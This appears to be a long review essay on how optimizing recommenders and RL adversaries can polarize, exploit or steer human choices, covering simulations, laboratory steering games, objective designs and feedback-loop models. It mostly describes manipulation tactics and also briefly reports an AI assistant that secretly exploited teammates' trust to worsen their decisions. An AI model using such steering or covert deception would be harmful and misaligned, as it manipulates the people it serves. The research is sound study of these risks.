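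For left-wing users, the system learned a three-stage strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence finding out the user's political views and the second quarter showing mostly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing posts to the user, who had moved further left. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't polarize the centrist, so it recommended what that user already liked. It also used the three-stage strategy on users with strong views who had not appeared in training.

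The strategy follows the same logic as showing item B. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks from the user described above. If ten right-wing posts were enough to bring that user to the 75 per cent limit (an invented figure), the system would get 1 click from those ten and 15 from the remaining 20, or 16 in all.

A much cruder system earned about as much. It recommended at random for the first third of the sequence, then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because their system repeatedly learned to tamper although it had little to gain from it. But random recommendations include some opposing posts, so the cruder system also unintentionally polarized its users a little. Its result therefore doesn't show exactly how much a recommender could earn without influencing anyone.

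The simulation is better evidence about the objective than about real recommenders. The researchers chose simple Q-learning over the neural-network version that industry prefers because it provably converges on the best policy. The simulation therefore shows which behaviour the objective rewards if polarization works as they assumed, but not whether a commercial system would find such a strategy among millions of users and videos.

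Kasirzadeh and Evans also doubt that rewarding predicted clicks would solve the problem. Suppose a user becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the feed. A system relying on a model of her earlier tastes would keep showing her little political news. To serve her well, the model would have to include the changes that would have happened anyway and leave out those the system caused, and nobody yet knows how to separate the two reliably.

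### Exploiting people without changing them

An optimizer can also raise engagement at a person's expense while leaving her preferences as they are. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that picks one video a day from 1,000. Five features of each video relate to the user's preferences, such as genre and story. Another five, such as cliffhangers, relate to her irrationalities. Her chance of watching the whole video is

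exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²),

where Δ_R measures how far the video is from her preferences and Δ_p how far it is from her irrationalities. Both kinds of match make her equally likely to finish it, but only a match with her preferences benefits her. Her reward for watching is 10 − 100Δ_R², compared with 0 for doing something else.

Averaged over 150 simulated users, a system that knew both their preferences and their irrationalities got its videos watched about 77 per cent of the time. The rate was about 46 per cent for an aligned system, which always picked the video closest to the user's preferences. Users' average reward was about −2.4 with the first system and about +3 with the aligned one.

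In an invented example, a system that maximizes completed videos chooses between two for a user. She has a 77 per cent chance of finishing the first, with a reward of −2 if she does, and a 46 per cent chance of finishing the second, with a reward of +3. The second suits her better (Δ_R² = 0.07, compared with 0.12 for the first) but has fewer hooks that work on her (Δ_p² = 0.71, compared with 0.14). The system picks the first because she is more likely to finish it.

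Systems that began with less information moved towards the same result. A system that knew only the user's preferences harmed her least at first, but served her worse after it learned her irrationalities from what she finished watching. One that knew only her irrationalities started out worse for her and then improved. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a system's knowledge of people's irrationalities is more dangerous than its knowledge of their preferences.

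The amount of harm in the simulation depends on what users could have been doing instead. If the formula for the user's reward began with 15 instead of 10, even the system that exploited irrationalities would leave her better off than not watching. The gap between 77 and 46 per cent doesn't depend on that number, but it does depend on the assumption that hooks work as well as content. The users' traits never change, so the simulation isn't evidence of preference shift. It does show that we can't tell from a rise in engagement alone whether a system is satisfying people, exploiting them or changing them.

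### Whose preferences should count

If a system changes what someone wants, it may have served her well by her new preferences but not by her old ones, or the reverse. A later paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), describes this problem with a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent's action a moves the world from state s to state s′ and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). A DR-MDP adds the person's cognitive state θ, which is everything that affects how she evaluates what happens, including her beliefs and emotions. Her reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), and the system's action can change θ as well as s.

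Their main example is Bob, who doesn't believe in conspiracy theories and rates being shown a conspiracy video at −100. Seeing one makes him a believer, and he then rates each further one at +100. If the system does nothing, he goes back to not believing. Recommenders trained with reinforcement learning usually add up rewards based on the person's judgement at each moment, using clicks as a proxy. Bob's ratings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps of conspiracy videos and 800 over ten, so the system scores higher by converting him than by leaving him alone.

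Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return from the second to the first. If her long-run average reward after the switch is higher than any policy could make it without the switch, an objective that adds up momentary rewards will favour switching her once the horizon is long enough. Under their definition, which is broader than the one based on causal diagrams, an objective creates incentives for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

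Shortening the horizon doesn't always help. It removes influence that takes many steps to achieve or to produce a reward, but it can also leave out later harms. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust the feed less afterwards, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

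Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for settings in which preferences change. The table applies each objective over ten steps to Bob, who starts as a non-believer.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Does the system convert Bob? | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Yes | Favours moving people into states that are easier to satisfy |
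| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes | Permits any influence that the changed person approves of |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | No | Holds people to old preferences and can make them miserable later |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as she would have developed without the system | No | Can't help her improve on that development and can still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but with no influence allowed | No | Often permits only doing nothing |
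| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | No | Still allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Depends on the version | Someone has to choose, and the system may still lead the person away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | No | Often permits only doing nothing |

Several of these objectives work well in Bob's case but fail in others. An AI with the initial-reward objective doesn't try to change Bob if he starts as a non-believer. If he starts as a believer, it keeps him one, and pulls him back if he changes his mind. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) found a related problem in simulations of assistants that draw users towards a model of their past values. When society changed, strong alignment to that model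 could stop users from adapting in time.

The initial-reward objective can also lead a system to change what a person wants. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. A system that follows his initial preferences encourages him to write, and then keeps him writing even though he now rates every step at −10. The natural-shifts objective fails in the same way, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the system.

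ParetoUD is the most cautious attempt to allow good influence. It permits a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. When two versions disagree as strongly as Bob's, it permits only doing nothing. Other proposals, such as *Constructive Alignment* (2026), limit how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences.

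We can't tell from the mathematics alone which objective is right. If the conspiracy videos were piano lessons that Bob hated at first and later loved, the same numbers would apply to a good teacher. Carroll and colleagues assumed that the system knew every possible reward function and how each one changed, and they still found no objective that worked in every case. Their model also has no direct way to express a preference about one's own preferences, such as Bob's wish never to become a believer, even though endorsed preferences often take that form.

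### Filling in the cognitive state

Carroll and colleagues do not specify what the cognitive state consists of. The addiction models offer some candidates, since a stored value, a gain on wanting and a stock of habit can all change with experience and alter what someone does next. Treating them as cognitive states is mostly an inference, because the two literatures have developed largely separately. It also depends on the assumption, built into recommenders, that a person's clicks show her judgement of what she sees.

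Suppose the person in the first example chooses by the softmax rule with β = 3. For her chance of clicking B to rise from 40 to 90 per cent, B's value relative to the alternative has to rise by 0.87. She may have learned that B is that much better than she expected, as with the chess lessons. B's value could also rise that far even if the reward from B never matched it, as in Redish's model of drugs. Or B's stored value could stay at 0.5 while the gain κ rose from 1 to 2.7, so that she wanted B more without enjoying it more. The optimizer would gain equally from showing her B in all three cases if her clicks rose on the same schedule.

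The models' predictions would differ if B got worse. If she were an ordinary learner, the optimizer could keep her clicking only by continuing to reward her, but with a raised gain or a strong habit, she could keep clicking often for longer. Which model is right therefore affects how much an optimizer could benefit from changing her without giving her anything in return.

Of these candidates, habit is the best supported by evidence from everyday app use. In the phone-use model that Allcott and colleagues fitted, one extra minute of daily use during a single three-week period adds a total of about 0.97 minutes across all later periods. An optimizer that counted every later period would therefore value the extra minute almost twice as highly as one that counted only the present. The true figure may be lower, since habits in the experiment didn't build up quite as the model predicted.

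A few papers have begun to join the two literatures. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) applied Redish's model to addictive behavior in software, not in the people who use it. *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (2025) comes closer to describing someone using a feed. It notes that models in which a person combines model-free and model-based control often leave out the changing influence of recommender systems, and it adds a recommender to them. Its results come from simulations of light and heavy use.

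*Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) uses an economic model in which past viewing builds up "addiction capital", which affects how much a person gets out of watching more now. The fitted model supplies the reward for training a simulator, which the researchers use to look for ways to reduce addictive behaviour. But they measure what a person gets out of a video by adding the predicted chance of a click to the share of the video watched. In this model, a person who watches a lot and regrets it would therefore appear to get a lot out of watching.

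## Laboratory tests of algorithms that steer human choices

The people in those simulations behaved exactly as the researchers' equations required. To test whether an algorithm can steer real people, researchers have mostly used short online games in which they control every reward. They deliberately reward the algorithm for getting people to make particular choices.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, developed a general way to build such algorithms, which they call adversaries. (Dezfouli had earlier helped to add the baseline to Redish's model of cocaine.)

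### From recorded choices to an adversary

Dezfouli and colleagues trained the adversary on a model of people because, although it could in principle learn from people directly, it needs far more practice than they can provide.

They started with records of people playing a game in which nobody was steering them, and fitted a recurrent neural network to predict each choice. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next, so it can summarize what has happened to a person so far. Before each choice, it updates its state x using the person's last action a, the reward r that followed, and whatever is now on the screen, o:

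x_t = f(x_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}, o_t)

A softmax layer then turns the state into a probability π_t(a) for each action. In a Q-learning model, the state would be one stored value per action, and f would be the prediction-error rule. Here the network learns f from the data. Training minimizes

L = −Σ log π_t(a_t),

where a_t is the action the person really took and the sum runs over all people and choices. An action to which the network gave a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the total, and one to which it gave 0.2 adds 1.61. The finished networks were tiny, with between 3 and 10 units.

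The researchers then froze the network and used reinforcement learning to train the adversary against it. In most of the games, the adversary could read the network's internal state. It chose which actions to reward or what to show on the screen next, and it earned points according to how well the network's behaviour matched the researchers' goal. It learned to maximize its total over the whole game, so it could give up points early to gain more later. It also had to keep to a budget of rewards, because otherwise it could reward the desired action every time and no other action at all.

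Finally, new people played the game. The network used each person's actions to update its summary, and the adversary used the summary to set the next reward. Dezfouli and colleagues call this a closed-loop adversary because its output depends on what the person does. Only the person was still learning at this stage, since the network and the adversary had finished training.

### Twenty-five rewards on each side

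*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the first game. A player chooses 100 times between a square on the left and a square on the right. A smiley face means a reward of one cent, and a sad face means no reward. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether each square will pay, and the player sees the result only for the square they pick. The adversary must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. It tries to get the player to choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

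Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their network to 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The 157 chose the target 70 per cent of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards.

For example, suppose a player is 90 per cent likely to choose the target on half of the trials and 50 per cent likely on the other half, and the adversary can tell which trials are which. It places all 50 rewards on the trials where the player is 90 per cent likely to choose the target.

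| | Target | Other square |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards assigned | 25 | 25 |
| Times chosen | 70 | 30 |
| Rewards the player finds | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| Share of choices that pay | 32% | 8% |

The player has good reason to think that the target gives a reward about four times as often. The adversary has kept to its budget and never given a false result, but it has controlled which results the player sees.

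The adversary's real tactics were more varied, as Dezfouli and colleagues found by simulating games against the network. The adversary usually began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the network had settled on the target, the adversary "burned" the other square's rewards by assigning them to turns when the network would probably not choose that square. It then rewarded the target only occasionally, which saved rewards for later and barely changed the network's choices. If the network began choosing the other square, the adversary rewarded the target more often for a while to bring it back. In one simulation, the network tended to return to the target after a single unrewarded try of the other square. The adversary learned to put a reward on the other square immediately after each try, when the network was about to switch back.

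The irregular rewards were a way to stretch a limited budget, which a feed doesn't have.

The adversary did better against the network, at 76.4 per cent, than against people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those who supplied the training data. Steering can also push players into situations that rarely come up in an ordinary game, where the network's predictions are less reliable.

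### An adversary built for the wrong learner

Dezfouli and colleagues built a second adversary for simulated Q-learners, which choose by applying the softmax rule to stored values. In the first half of the game, it assigned a few rewards to the target square and none to the other, which was enough to keep the chance of a target choice at 70 to 80 per cent. Towards the end, it used up the other square's rewards and rewarded the target more often to cancel out their effect. The researchers then swapped the two adversaries.

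| Adversary built for | Tested on | Target choices |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | Q-learners | 73.4% |
| People | People | 70% |
| People | Network fitted to people | 76.4% |
| Q-learners | Network fitted to people | 58.1% |
| People | Network fitted to Q-learners | 55.2% |

The adversary built for Q-learners had less than a third of the other adversary's advantage over chance when playing against the network fitted to people. Nobody tested it on live players, so 58 per cent is an estimate of how it would do against them.

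Dan and Loewenstein had found the same weakness in simulations. A fixed schedule of rewards optimized for a Q-learner led it to choose the target 64 per cent of the time. With a schedule optimized for a different model of choice, the Q-learner chose the target only 53 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 55 per cent achieved by a simple rule of thumb that placed the target's rewards first and the other option's last.

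Other research helps explain why Q-learning is a poor stand-in for people. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, analysed 862 people who chose repeatedly among four options with drifting payoffs. A recurrent network predicted 68.3 per cent of the choices of people it had not seen. The best model based on Q-learning, picked from many variants, predicted 60.6 per cent, and random guessing would predict 25 per cent. The researchers then let the model learn any update rule, but still had it store only a value for each option and a tendency to repeat actions. That raised the figure only to 60.8 per cent, so the update rule was not the problem. People seem to remember more about their past rewards than a running value for each option can hold.

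It is less clear what people remember. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets covering 594 people and found that a model combining fast working memory with a slow, habit-like process explained their choices better than standard value learning. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reports that in a four-option game, people valued the option they had just chosen at the last reward it gave, without averaging in earlier ones.

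Simple value learning predicts people far better than chance, so it is still useful for describing broad tendencies, such as posting sooner after more likes. It is less useful for estimating how far an optimizer could steer someone, because a simulation with Q-learners as users could find tactics that would fail on people and miss others that would work. Platforms don't have to rely on such simple models. To build an adversary that worked on people, Dezfouli and colleagues needed only about 48,000 recorded choices, a tiny fraction of what a large feed records in a day.

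### Inducing mistakes and building trust

The second game tested attention. Players pressed the space bar when they saw a common signal, such as an orange circle, and did nothing when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare signal appeared in 35 of the 350 trials. The adversary could choose when the rare signal appeared but not how often. It received no information about the player's performance, so it could not adapt to individuals.

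The network learned from 770 people who had seen the signals in random order. The 139 people who then faced the adversary made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 for those who saw the random order. Players made more errors on the rare signal as the game went on, so the adversary placed more of these signals towards the end. It could not put them all there, because players would then have needed to stay alert only briefly. The effect was small, though the adversary could change only the order of the signals. The game offered no rewards to learn from, so the result is evidence about lapses of attention and not about learned values.

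The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, an investor received 20 units and sent some amount I to a trustee. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the trustee returned a share f of the tripled sum. The investor finished the round with 20 − I + 3If and the trustee with 3I(1 − f). People played the investor and earned one cent per unit, while an adversary played the trustee. The network learned from 232 people whose trustee had repaid at random. These people generally invested more after a generous repayment.

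Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal. Setting the two expressions equal shows what fairness requires in a single round:

f = 2/3 − 10/(3I)

If the investor sends 10, repaying one third leaves both players with 20. If the investor sends 20, equal earnings require repaying half. Below 5, no repayment can close the gap, because the investor is already ahead. Raising investments first could therefore help the fair adversary equalize earnings. It repaid generously in early rounds to build trust, then moved towards repaying in proportion to what the investor sent. In a test on 155 people, it left a smaller gap in earnings than random repayment did.

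The selfish adversary, tested on 209 people, also repaid generously at first. If an investor sent very little in the early rounds, the adversary returned up to 75 per cent of the tripled sum. It later cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

Like the system that showed item B in the clicking example, this adversary accepts an early loss. But Dezfouli and colleagues didn't compare it with a trustee that kept everything from the start, so their results can't show how much the adversary gained from its early generosity.

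*Learning to Lie* (2025) describes a similar use of trust in a group. An AI assistant learned to predict how its human teammates' trust in it would change, and used those predictions to make the team's decisions worse. The teammates did not know the assistant was working against them.

Others have used the method to help people cooperate. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied groups of four who received money from a shared pool and could pay some back. Any money they paid back grew by 40 per cent. The researchers trained networks to imitate human players, then used those networks to train a planner to divide up the pool. In 40 groups of new people, players took home about 150 per cent more with the planner than under the best of three hand-designed rules, and the money was shared more equally. The planner often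 stopped giving money to some players, but usually only for a few rounds. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a planner to recommend which players in a network should be connected. Groups finished with 77.7 per cent cooperation, compared with 42.8 per cent in networks that never changed.

The same procedure can therefore exploit or help people, depending on the objective. In both cooperation studies, however, the researchers decided what counted as a good result for the players.

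### One contest, two conclusions

Dan and Loewenstein introduced the two-option game for the Choice Engineering Competition, a contest to compare two ways of influencing people. A choice architect relies on psychological principles, such as the power of first impressions, while a choice engineer optimizes the rewards using a mathematical model of how people choose. About 6 × 10⁴⁶ fixed schedules satisfy the rule of 25 rewards per option, so an engineer has to search them by simulation.

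Research teams could enter a static track, where every reward was fixed in advance, or a dynamic track, where a program responded to each player's choices. Each of the 3,521 players played under a single reward schedule, and the organizers assigned more players to the schedules that were doing well.

The organizers concluded that engineering was the most successful approach in the contest, according to *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025). Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the best schedule came from CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia, and Exploration), a model that combines several tendencies in human choice. That schedule beat those based on Q-learning and those based on intuition alone.

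One group of entrants, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, built their algorithm on a hunch that people are attracted to patterns. Their 2025 paper, *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, reports that it did better than every other entry, static or dynamic. Its 262 players chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time. The hunch came from watching colleagues try out early schedules. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the colleagues kept saying they had worked out the logic.

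The algorithm, RaCaS (for "regularity as carrot and stick"), gave players a pattern to find. It paid players at regular intervals if they kept choosing the target, and the intervals changed during the game.

| Trials | Target choices that pay |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | Every second |
| 12–25 | Every third |
| 26–40 | Every fourth |
| 41–60 | Every fifth |
| 61–80 | Every fourth |
| 81–100 | Every third |

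If the player tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they had committed to the target again. The algorithm placed most of the other option's rewards on trials where it predicted the player would choose the target, and left the rest for the end.

The two conclusions probably concern different tracks. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe an earlier version of the organizers' paper as a report on the static track, whereas RaCaS won the dynamic one. In their comparisons, the best static schedule reached about 65 per cent, roughly 5 points behind RaCaS. But a schedule that can respond to each player has an advantage whatever ideas it is based on. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, responding to the player raised the engineer's result against a Q-learner from 64 to 70 per cent. RaCaS's lead over the best static schedule is therefore no larger than one might expect from adapting alone,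 and is weak evidence on whether hunches work better than models.

The engineers won the static track only narrowly. The RaCaS team also entered a static schedule based on intuition, which reached about 64 per cent, and the team reports that this was not significantly different from the winner. Among dynamic methods, the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues built from a model of human choices reached 70 per cent in a separate experiment with the same rules, which supports the engineers' approach. A contest compares only the entries it receives, so a single strong or weak team can decide which approach appears better. The evidence is clearest against Q-learning as a model of people, since both conclusions count against it.

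It is also uncertain whether RaCaS worked because of its regularity. The algorithm also hid the other option's rewards, as in the invented example. From the reported averages, I estimate that about 27 per cent of target choices were rewarded, compared with about 21 per cent of choices of the other option. A player who ignored the pattern and only tracked rewards would also have come to prefer the target. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden rewards strengthened the preference, and that they can't distinguish a liking for predictability from a feeling of control or an aversion to risk. A useful comparison would have been an algorithm that hid the same rewards but rewarded target choices at irregular intervals.

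If regularity did matter, the result would fit White and colleagues' theory that people enjoy reducing uncertainty. The pattern in RaCaS was easy to learn but kept changing, so players always had a little more uncertainty to reduce.

Steering by RaCaS cost players at least 3 cents out of roughly 29. They found about 25 rewards on average, no more than they could expect from choosing at random. Players under the other algorithms found 30.6 if they divided their choices fairly evenly, and 28.6 if they didn't. Someone who always chooses the target can collect only its 25 rewards, however the algorithm arranges them, and misses the other 25. Among RaCaS players, those who divided their choices evenly found 28 rewards and the rest found 24.6. Part of that difference may reflect the kind of person who keeps exploring, since the players who divided their choices evenly were also the most likely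 to find the leftover rewards at the end.

### An audit for steering

In *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 workshop paper, George, Iyer and colleagues looked for traces of steering in people's choices. They fitted neural networks with only four units to behaviour in the two-option game and the attention game. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, networks of about this size predicted individual choices better than classical models across six reward-learning tasks. These networks are also small enough for researchers to plot how their internal state changes after each event.

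George and colleagues focus on fixed points, the preferences at which the network would settle if the same event kept happening. For example, if a Q-learner keeps choosing an option and never gets a reward, the option's stored value settles at zero. In the fitted networks, the fixed point for unrewarded choices of one option moved from −0.24 without an adversary to +1.11 with one. As log-odds, these values correspond to choosing that option 44 and 75 per cent of the time. The fixed points for rewarded choices did not shift significantly. This fits the adversary's tactics. With only 25 rewards per option, most choices go unrewarded, so the adversary depends heavily on what people do after those choices.

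A large shift in a fixed point can accompany a small change in behaviour. In the attention game, the fixed point for the rare signal moved from −2.81 to +1.32, equivalent to going from 6 to 79 per cent, but the adversary had caused Dezfouli and colleagues' players to make only about two extra errors.

The shift also doesn't prove that the adversary changed how people learn. When a choice goes unrewarded in a game against an adversary, the player is often already set on the target. A network fitted to those games could learn that people carry on after an unrewarded choice, even if the same people would have behaved the same way in an ordinary game.

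George and colleagues also report that people's fixed points without an adversary predicted how susceptible they were to steering, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36 per cent who resisted started close to indifferent. If susceptibility here means the change from a person's starting point, part of this correlation is expected, because someone who starts low has more room to rise.

They propose an audit in which an auditor would fit a small network to each user's log, calculate the fixed point for unrewarded choices and flag anyone whose value had drifted outside the normal range. This would be hard to apply to a feed. In the game, the log records whether each choice paid a cent, but a feed's log doesn't record whether the viewer enjoyed a clip. The auditor would also need a group of unsteered users to establish the normal range, and on most platforms everyone sees an optimized feed. Even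 then, a user's value might drift because the feed had improved and they had become more patient with occasional dull clips.

### From a hundred clicks to lasting values

These experiments are the most direct evidence in this area that an algorithm can learn from a record of people's behaviour how to steer them. But the experimental conditions were very different from those of a feed. The players had no reason to prefer one square over the other, and a typical RaCaS player earned a bonus of about 25 cents on top of a 40-cent fee. With so little at stake, they may have put little effort into checking the other option. People might be harder to steer when they have firm preferences or more to lose.

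The adversaries also had powers that a feed lacks. They controlled every reward in the game, and players who wanted their full bonus had to keep choosing to the end. Someone using a feed can put down the phone, ask a friend or open another app. But a feed can influence a person over years, rather than over 100 choices in a single session, and no rule requires it to treat two options equally.

Most of the adversaries had finished training before they were tested on people, so they responded to each player's history but did not learn from their own successes and failures. Koster and colleagues did retrain their planner, using data from earlier experiments, before testing it again. Researchers have let an optimizer and its users keep adapting to each other over long periods only in simulations.

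The most important limit is that, in the two-option game, the researchers measured only choices and stopped after the hundredth. Choosing the target 70 per cent of the time could reflect a higher learned value, a habit or a mistaken belief about which square gives more reward. Such a belief would be reasonable given the results the player had seen, and it might disappear as soon as someone explained the trick.

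A follow-up experiment could distinguish these possibilities. The researchers could tell half of the players that both squares had held 25 rewards, then have everyone choose between the same squares a week later, with no adversary and equal chances of a reward. If only the uninformed players still favoured the target, the adversary would mainly have changed what people believed. If the informed players favoured it too, the adversary would have changed something that learning the facts didn't correct.

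## What happens when both sides keep learning

In most of the laboratory games, only the player was still learning. On a real platform, the viewer and the feed both keep learning. What the feed shows her partly shapes her tastes, which influence the clicks it uses to choose what to show next. This feedback can amplify or weaken a small change in her tastes or in what the feed shows.

### Loop gain

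Suppose a feed shows only two kinds of video, politics and sport. Let p be the share of politics the viewer would choose for herself, and e the share the feed shows her. At each step, her preference moves a tenth of the way towards what she sees:

p ← p + 0.1(e − p)

The feed responds to her lean, meaning how far p is from an even split:

e = 0.5 + g(p − 0.5)

If g is 1, the feed shows the mix she would choose. If g is 1.5, the feed exaggerates her lean by half, as a system might if it favours whatever gets the most clicks. If g is 0.8, the feed tones her lean down, as a system might if it adds variety on purpose. The table follows a viewer who starts with a lean of 0.02 towards politics.

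| Steps | Lean if the feed always shows 53% politics | Lean with g = 1.5 | Lean with g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.033 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 0.029 | 0.068 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.030 | 0.229 | 0.007 |

If the feed is fixed at 53 per cent, she moves towards it and stops. When g is 1.5, the feed also starts at 53 per cent, but it moves further away each time she approaches. Substituting one equation into the other shows that each step multiplies her lean by 1 + 0.1(g − 1), which is 1.05 when g is 1.5 and 0.98 when g is 0.8.

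The loop gain is the lean after one trip round the loop, once both sides have fully responded, divided by the lean at the start. This viewer eventually matches whatever the feed shows her, so the loop gain equals g. A lean grows if the loop gain is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Growth is limited because a feed can't show more than 100 per cent politics. With g = 1.5, the feed reaches 100 per cent after 58 steps, and her preference then catches up.

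### Describing both halves

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, call a description of this kind a formal interaction model. Each side has an internal state, a rule for how inputs change that state, and a rule for how the state produces outputs. Each side's outputs are the other's inputs. The definition excludes any model in which the person's state would develop the same way whatever the system did. Many standard recommenders treat a person's preferences as fixed quantities to estimate, an assumption that doesn't fit this definition.

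In one of their examples, a viewer's attention span halves at each step but gains an amount equal to the quality of the video, and her watch time is quality multiplied by attention span. If quality stays at 1, her attention span and watch time both settle at 2. If quality then doubles, her watch time immediately doubles to 4, then rises with her attention span until it settles at 8. An engineer who measured only the immediate change would see a third of the eventual increase.

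Dean and colleagues list four uses for such models: specifying interactions so that engineers can build them into simulators, monitoring real interactions, anticipating effects on society, and controlling those effects. They found that research on recommenders had concentrated on anticipating and controlling effects. They found much less work on monitoring, which researchers would need to estimate the loop gain of a real feed.

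### An opinion with an anchor

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, analysed a person who gets news on one issue from a personalised site. Her opinion o lies between −1 and 1, and each article n takes one side, −1 or 1. After each article, her opinion becomes

o ← a·o₀ + b·o + c·n,

where o₀ is her starting opinion and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. The weight a acts as an anchor, because it keeps pulling her back to the views she arrived with. She clicks with probability ½ + ½·o·n, so she prefers articles that agree with her. The site usually shows whichever side has earned the higher share of clicks so far, and shows the other side with a small probability ε.

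The site doesn't plan ahead, so it has no incentive to influence her in the sense of the clicking example. It still changes her opinion, because the articles she clicks determine what it shows next and every headline affects her whether or not she clicks it. The table shows the long-run averages that the formulas give for someone who starts at 0.30, with a and c both at 0.15.

| Chance of showing the less-clicked side | Opinion if the site favours her side | Click rate | Opinion if it favours the other side | Click rate |
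|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 77% | −0.30 | 64% |
| 25% | 0.40 | 60% | −0.10 | 53% |
| 50% (random) | 0.15 | 50% | 0.15 | 50% |

The same person can end up with an opinion of 0.60 or −0.30, depending partly on which articles she happens to click early on. More randomness reduces both the site's influence and its clicks. Raising ε from 5 to 25 per cent cuts the shift in her opinion, measured against random news, by 44 per cent. If the site favours her side, it also loses 63 per cent of the extra clicks it gained from personalising.

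The anchor limits the drift. If the site showed only one side, her opinion would settle at a weighted average, with weight c/(a + c) on that side and a/(a + c) on her starting opinion. When a and c are equal, her opinion moves half as far as it would without an anchor. If a were zero, a site with ε at 5 per cent would move her opinion to 0.9 or −0.9 wherever it started.

Rossi and colleagues point out that their model represents a single user and leaves out social connections. They also cite research on Facebook in which people's social connections filtered political content more than the ranking algorithm did.

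### When the drift stops

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens without an anchor. In its model, a person's interest in an item can take any value. The interest is weakly degenerate if it keeps reaching values ever further from where it began, and strongly degenerate if it moves away without limit and never comes back. Strong degeneracy occurs if each change has a limited size and interest tends to keep rising once it is high enough and keep falling once it is low enough. Weak degeneracy requires only that interest always has some chance of moving further out. An interest that usually stays near neutral but has rare, ever larger swings is also weakly degenerate, so weak degeneracy alone is not much cause for alarm.

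They then simulated five recommenders, each showing five items at a time for 5,000 steps, and found that better predictions made interests drift faster. For most of the items that came to dominate, a click raised the person's interest by a small amount specific to the item, and ignoring the item lowered it by the same amount. Interests drifted fastest under a recommender that was given these amounts and always showed the items whose appeal could grow most quickly. It also got the most clicks in the long run. Drift was next fastest under a recommender that was given the person's current interests, then under two standard methods that had to learn from clicks, and slowest under random recommendations.

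Some random exploration usually slows the drift, but it can speed it up by helping the system discover the items whose appeal grows fastest. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the reliable way to prevent degeneracy is to show each item only a limited number of times, which requires a supply of new items that grows at least in proportion to time. Short-video apps have such a supply, but an "item" in the model can also be a whole category, such as videos that make a person angry, and a feed may never run out of those. The limit would then have to apply to the category.

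Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues objected in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021) that Jiang and colleagues treated items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders use a person's reaction to one item to predict her reactions to similar ones. Their own model gives each item a score based on its features and the system's estimate of the person's tastes. The score determines both the chance that the system shows her the item and the system's prediction of how likely she is to like it. Her true chance of liking it is always a little further from 50 per cent than the system predicts.

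For example, if the score implies a 62 per cent chance that a person of medium sensitivity (0.5 on their scale from 0 to 1) will like an item, her true chance is 79 per cent. The system learns that its estimate was too low and raises the score, but her preference then strengthens too, so the estimate is again too low. The gap shrinks as her opinion becomes firmer, and by the time the system predicts 88.1 per cent, the true figure is 88.6. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that as long as the items' features vary enough, the system's estimate of her tastes keeps growing in size. Her preference is stable only if she is completely indifferent, and any slight leaning moves her away from indifference.

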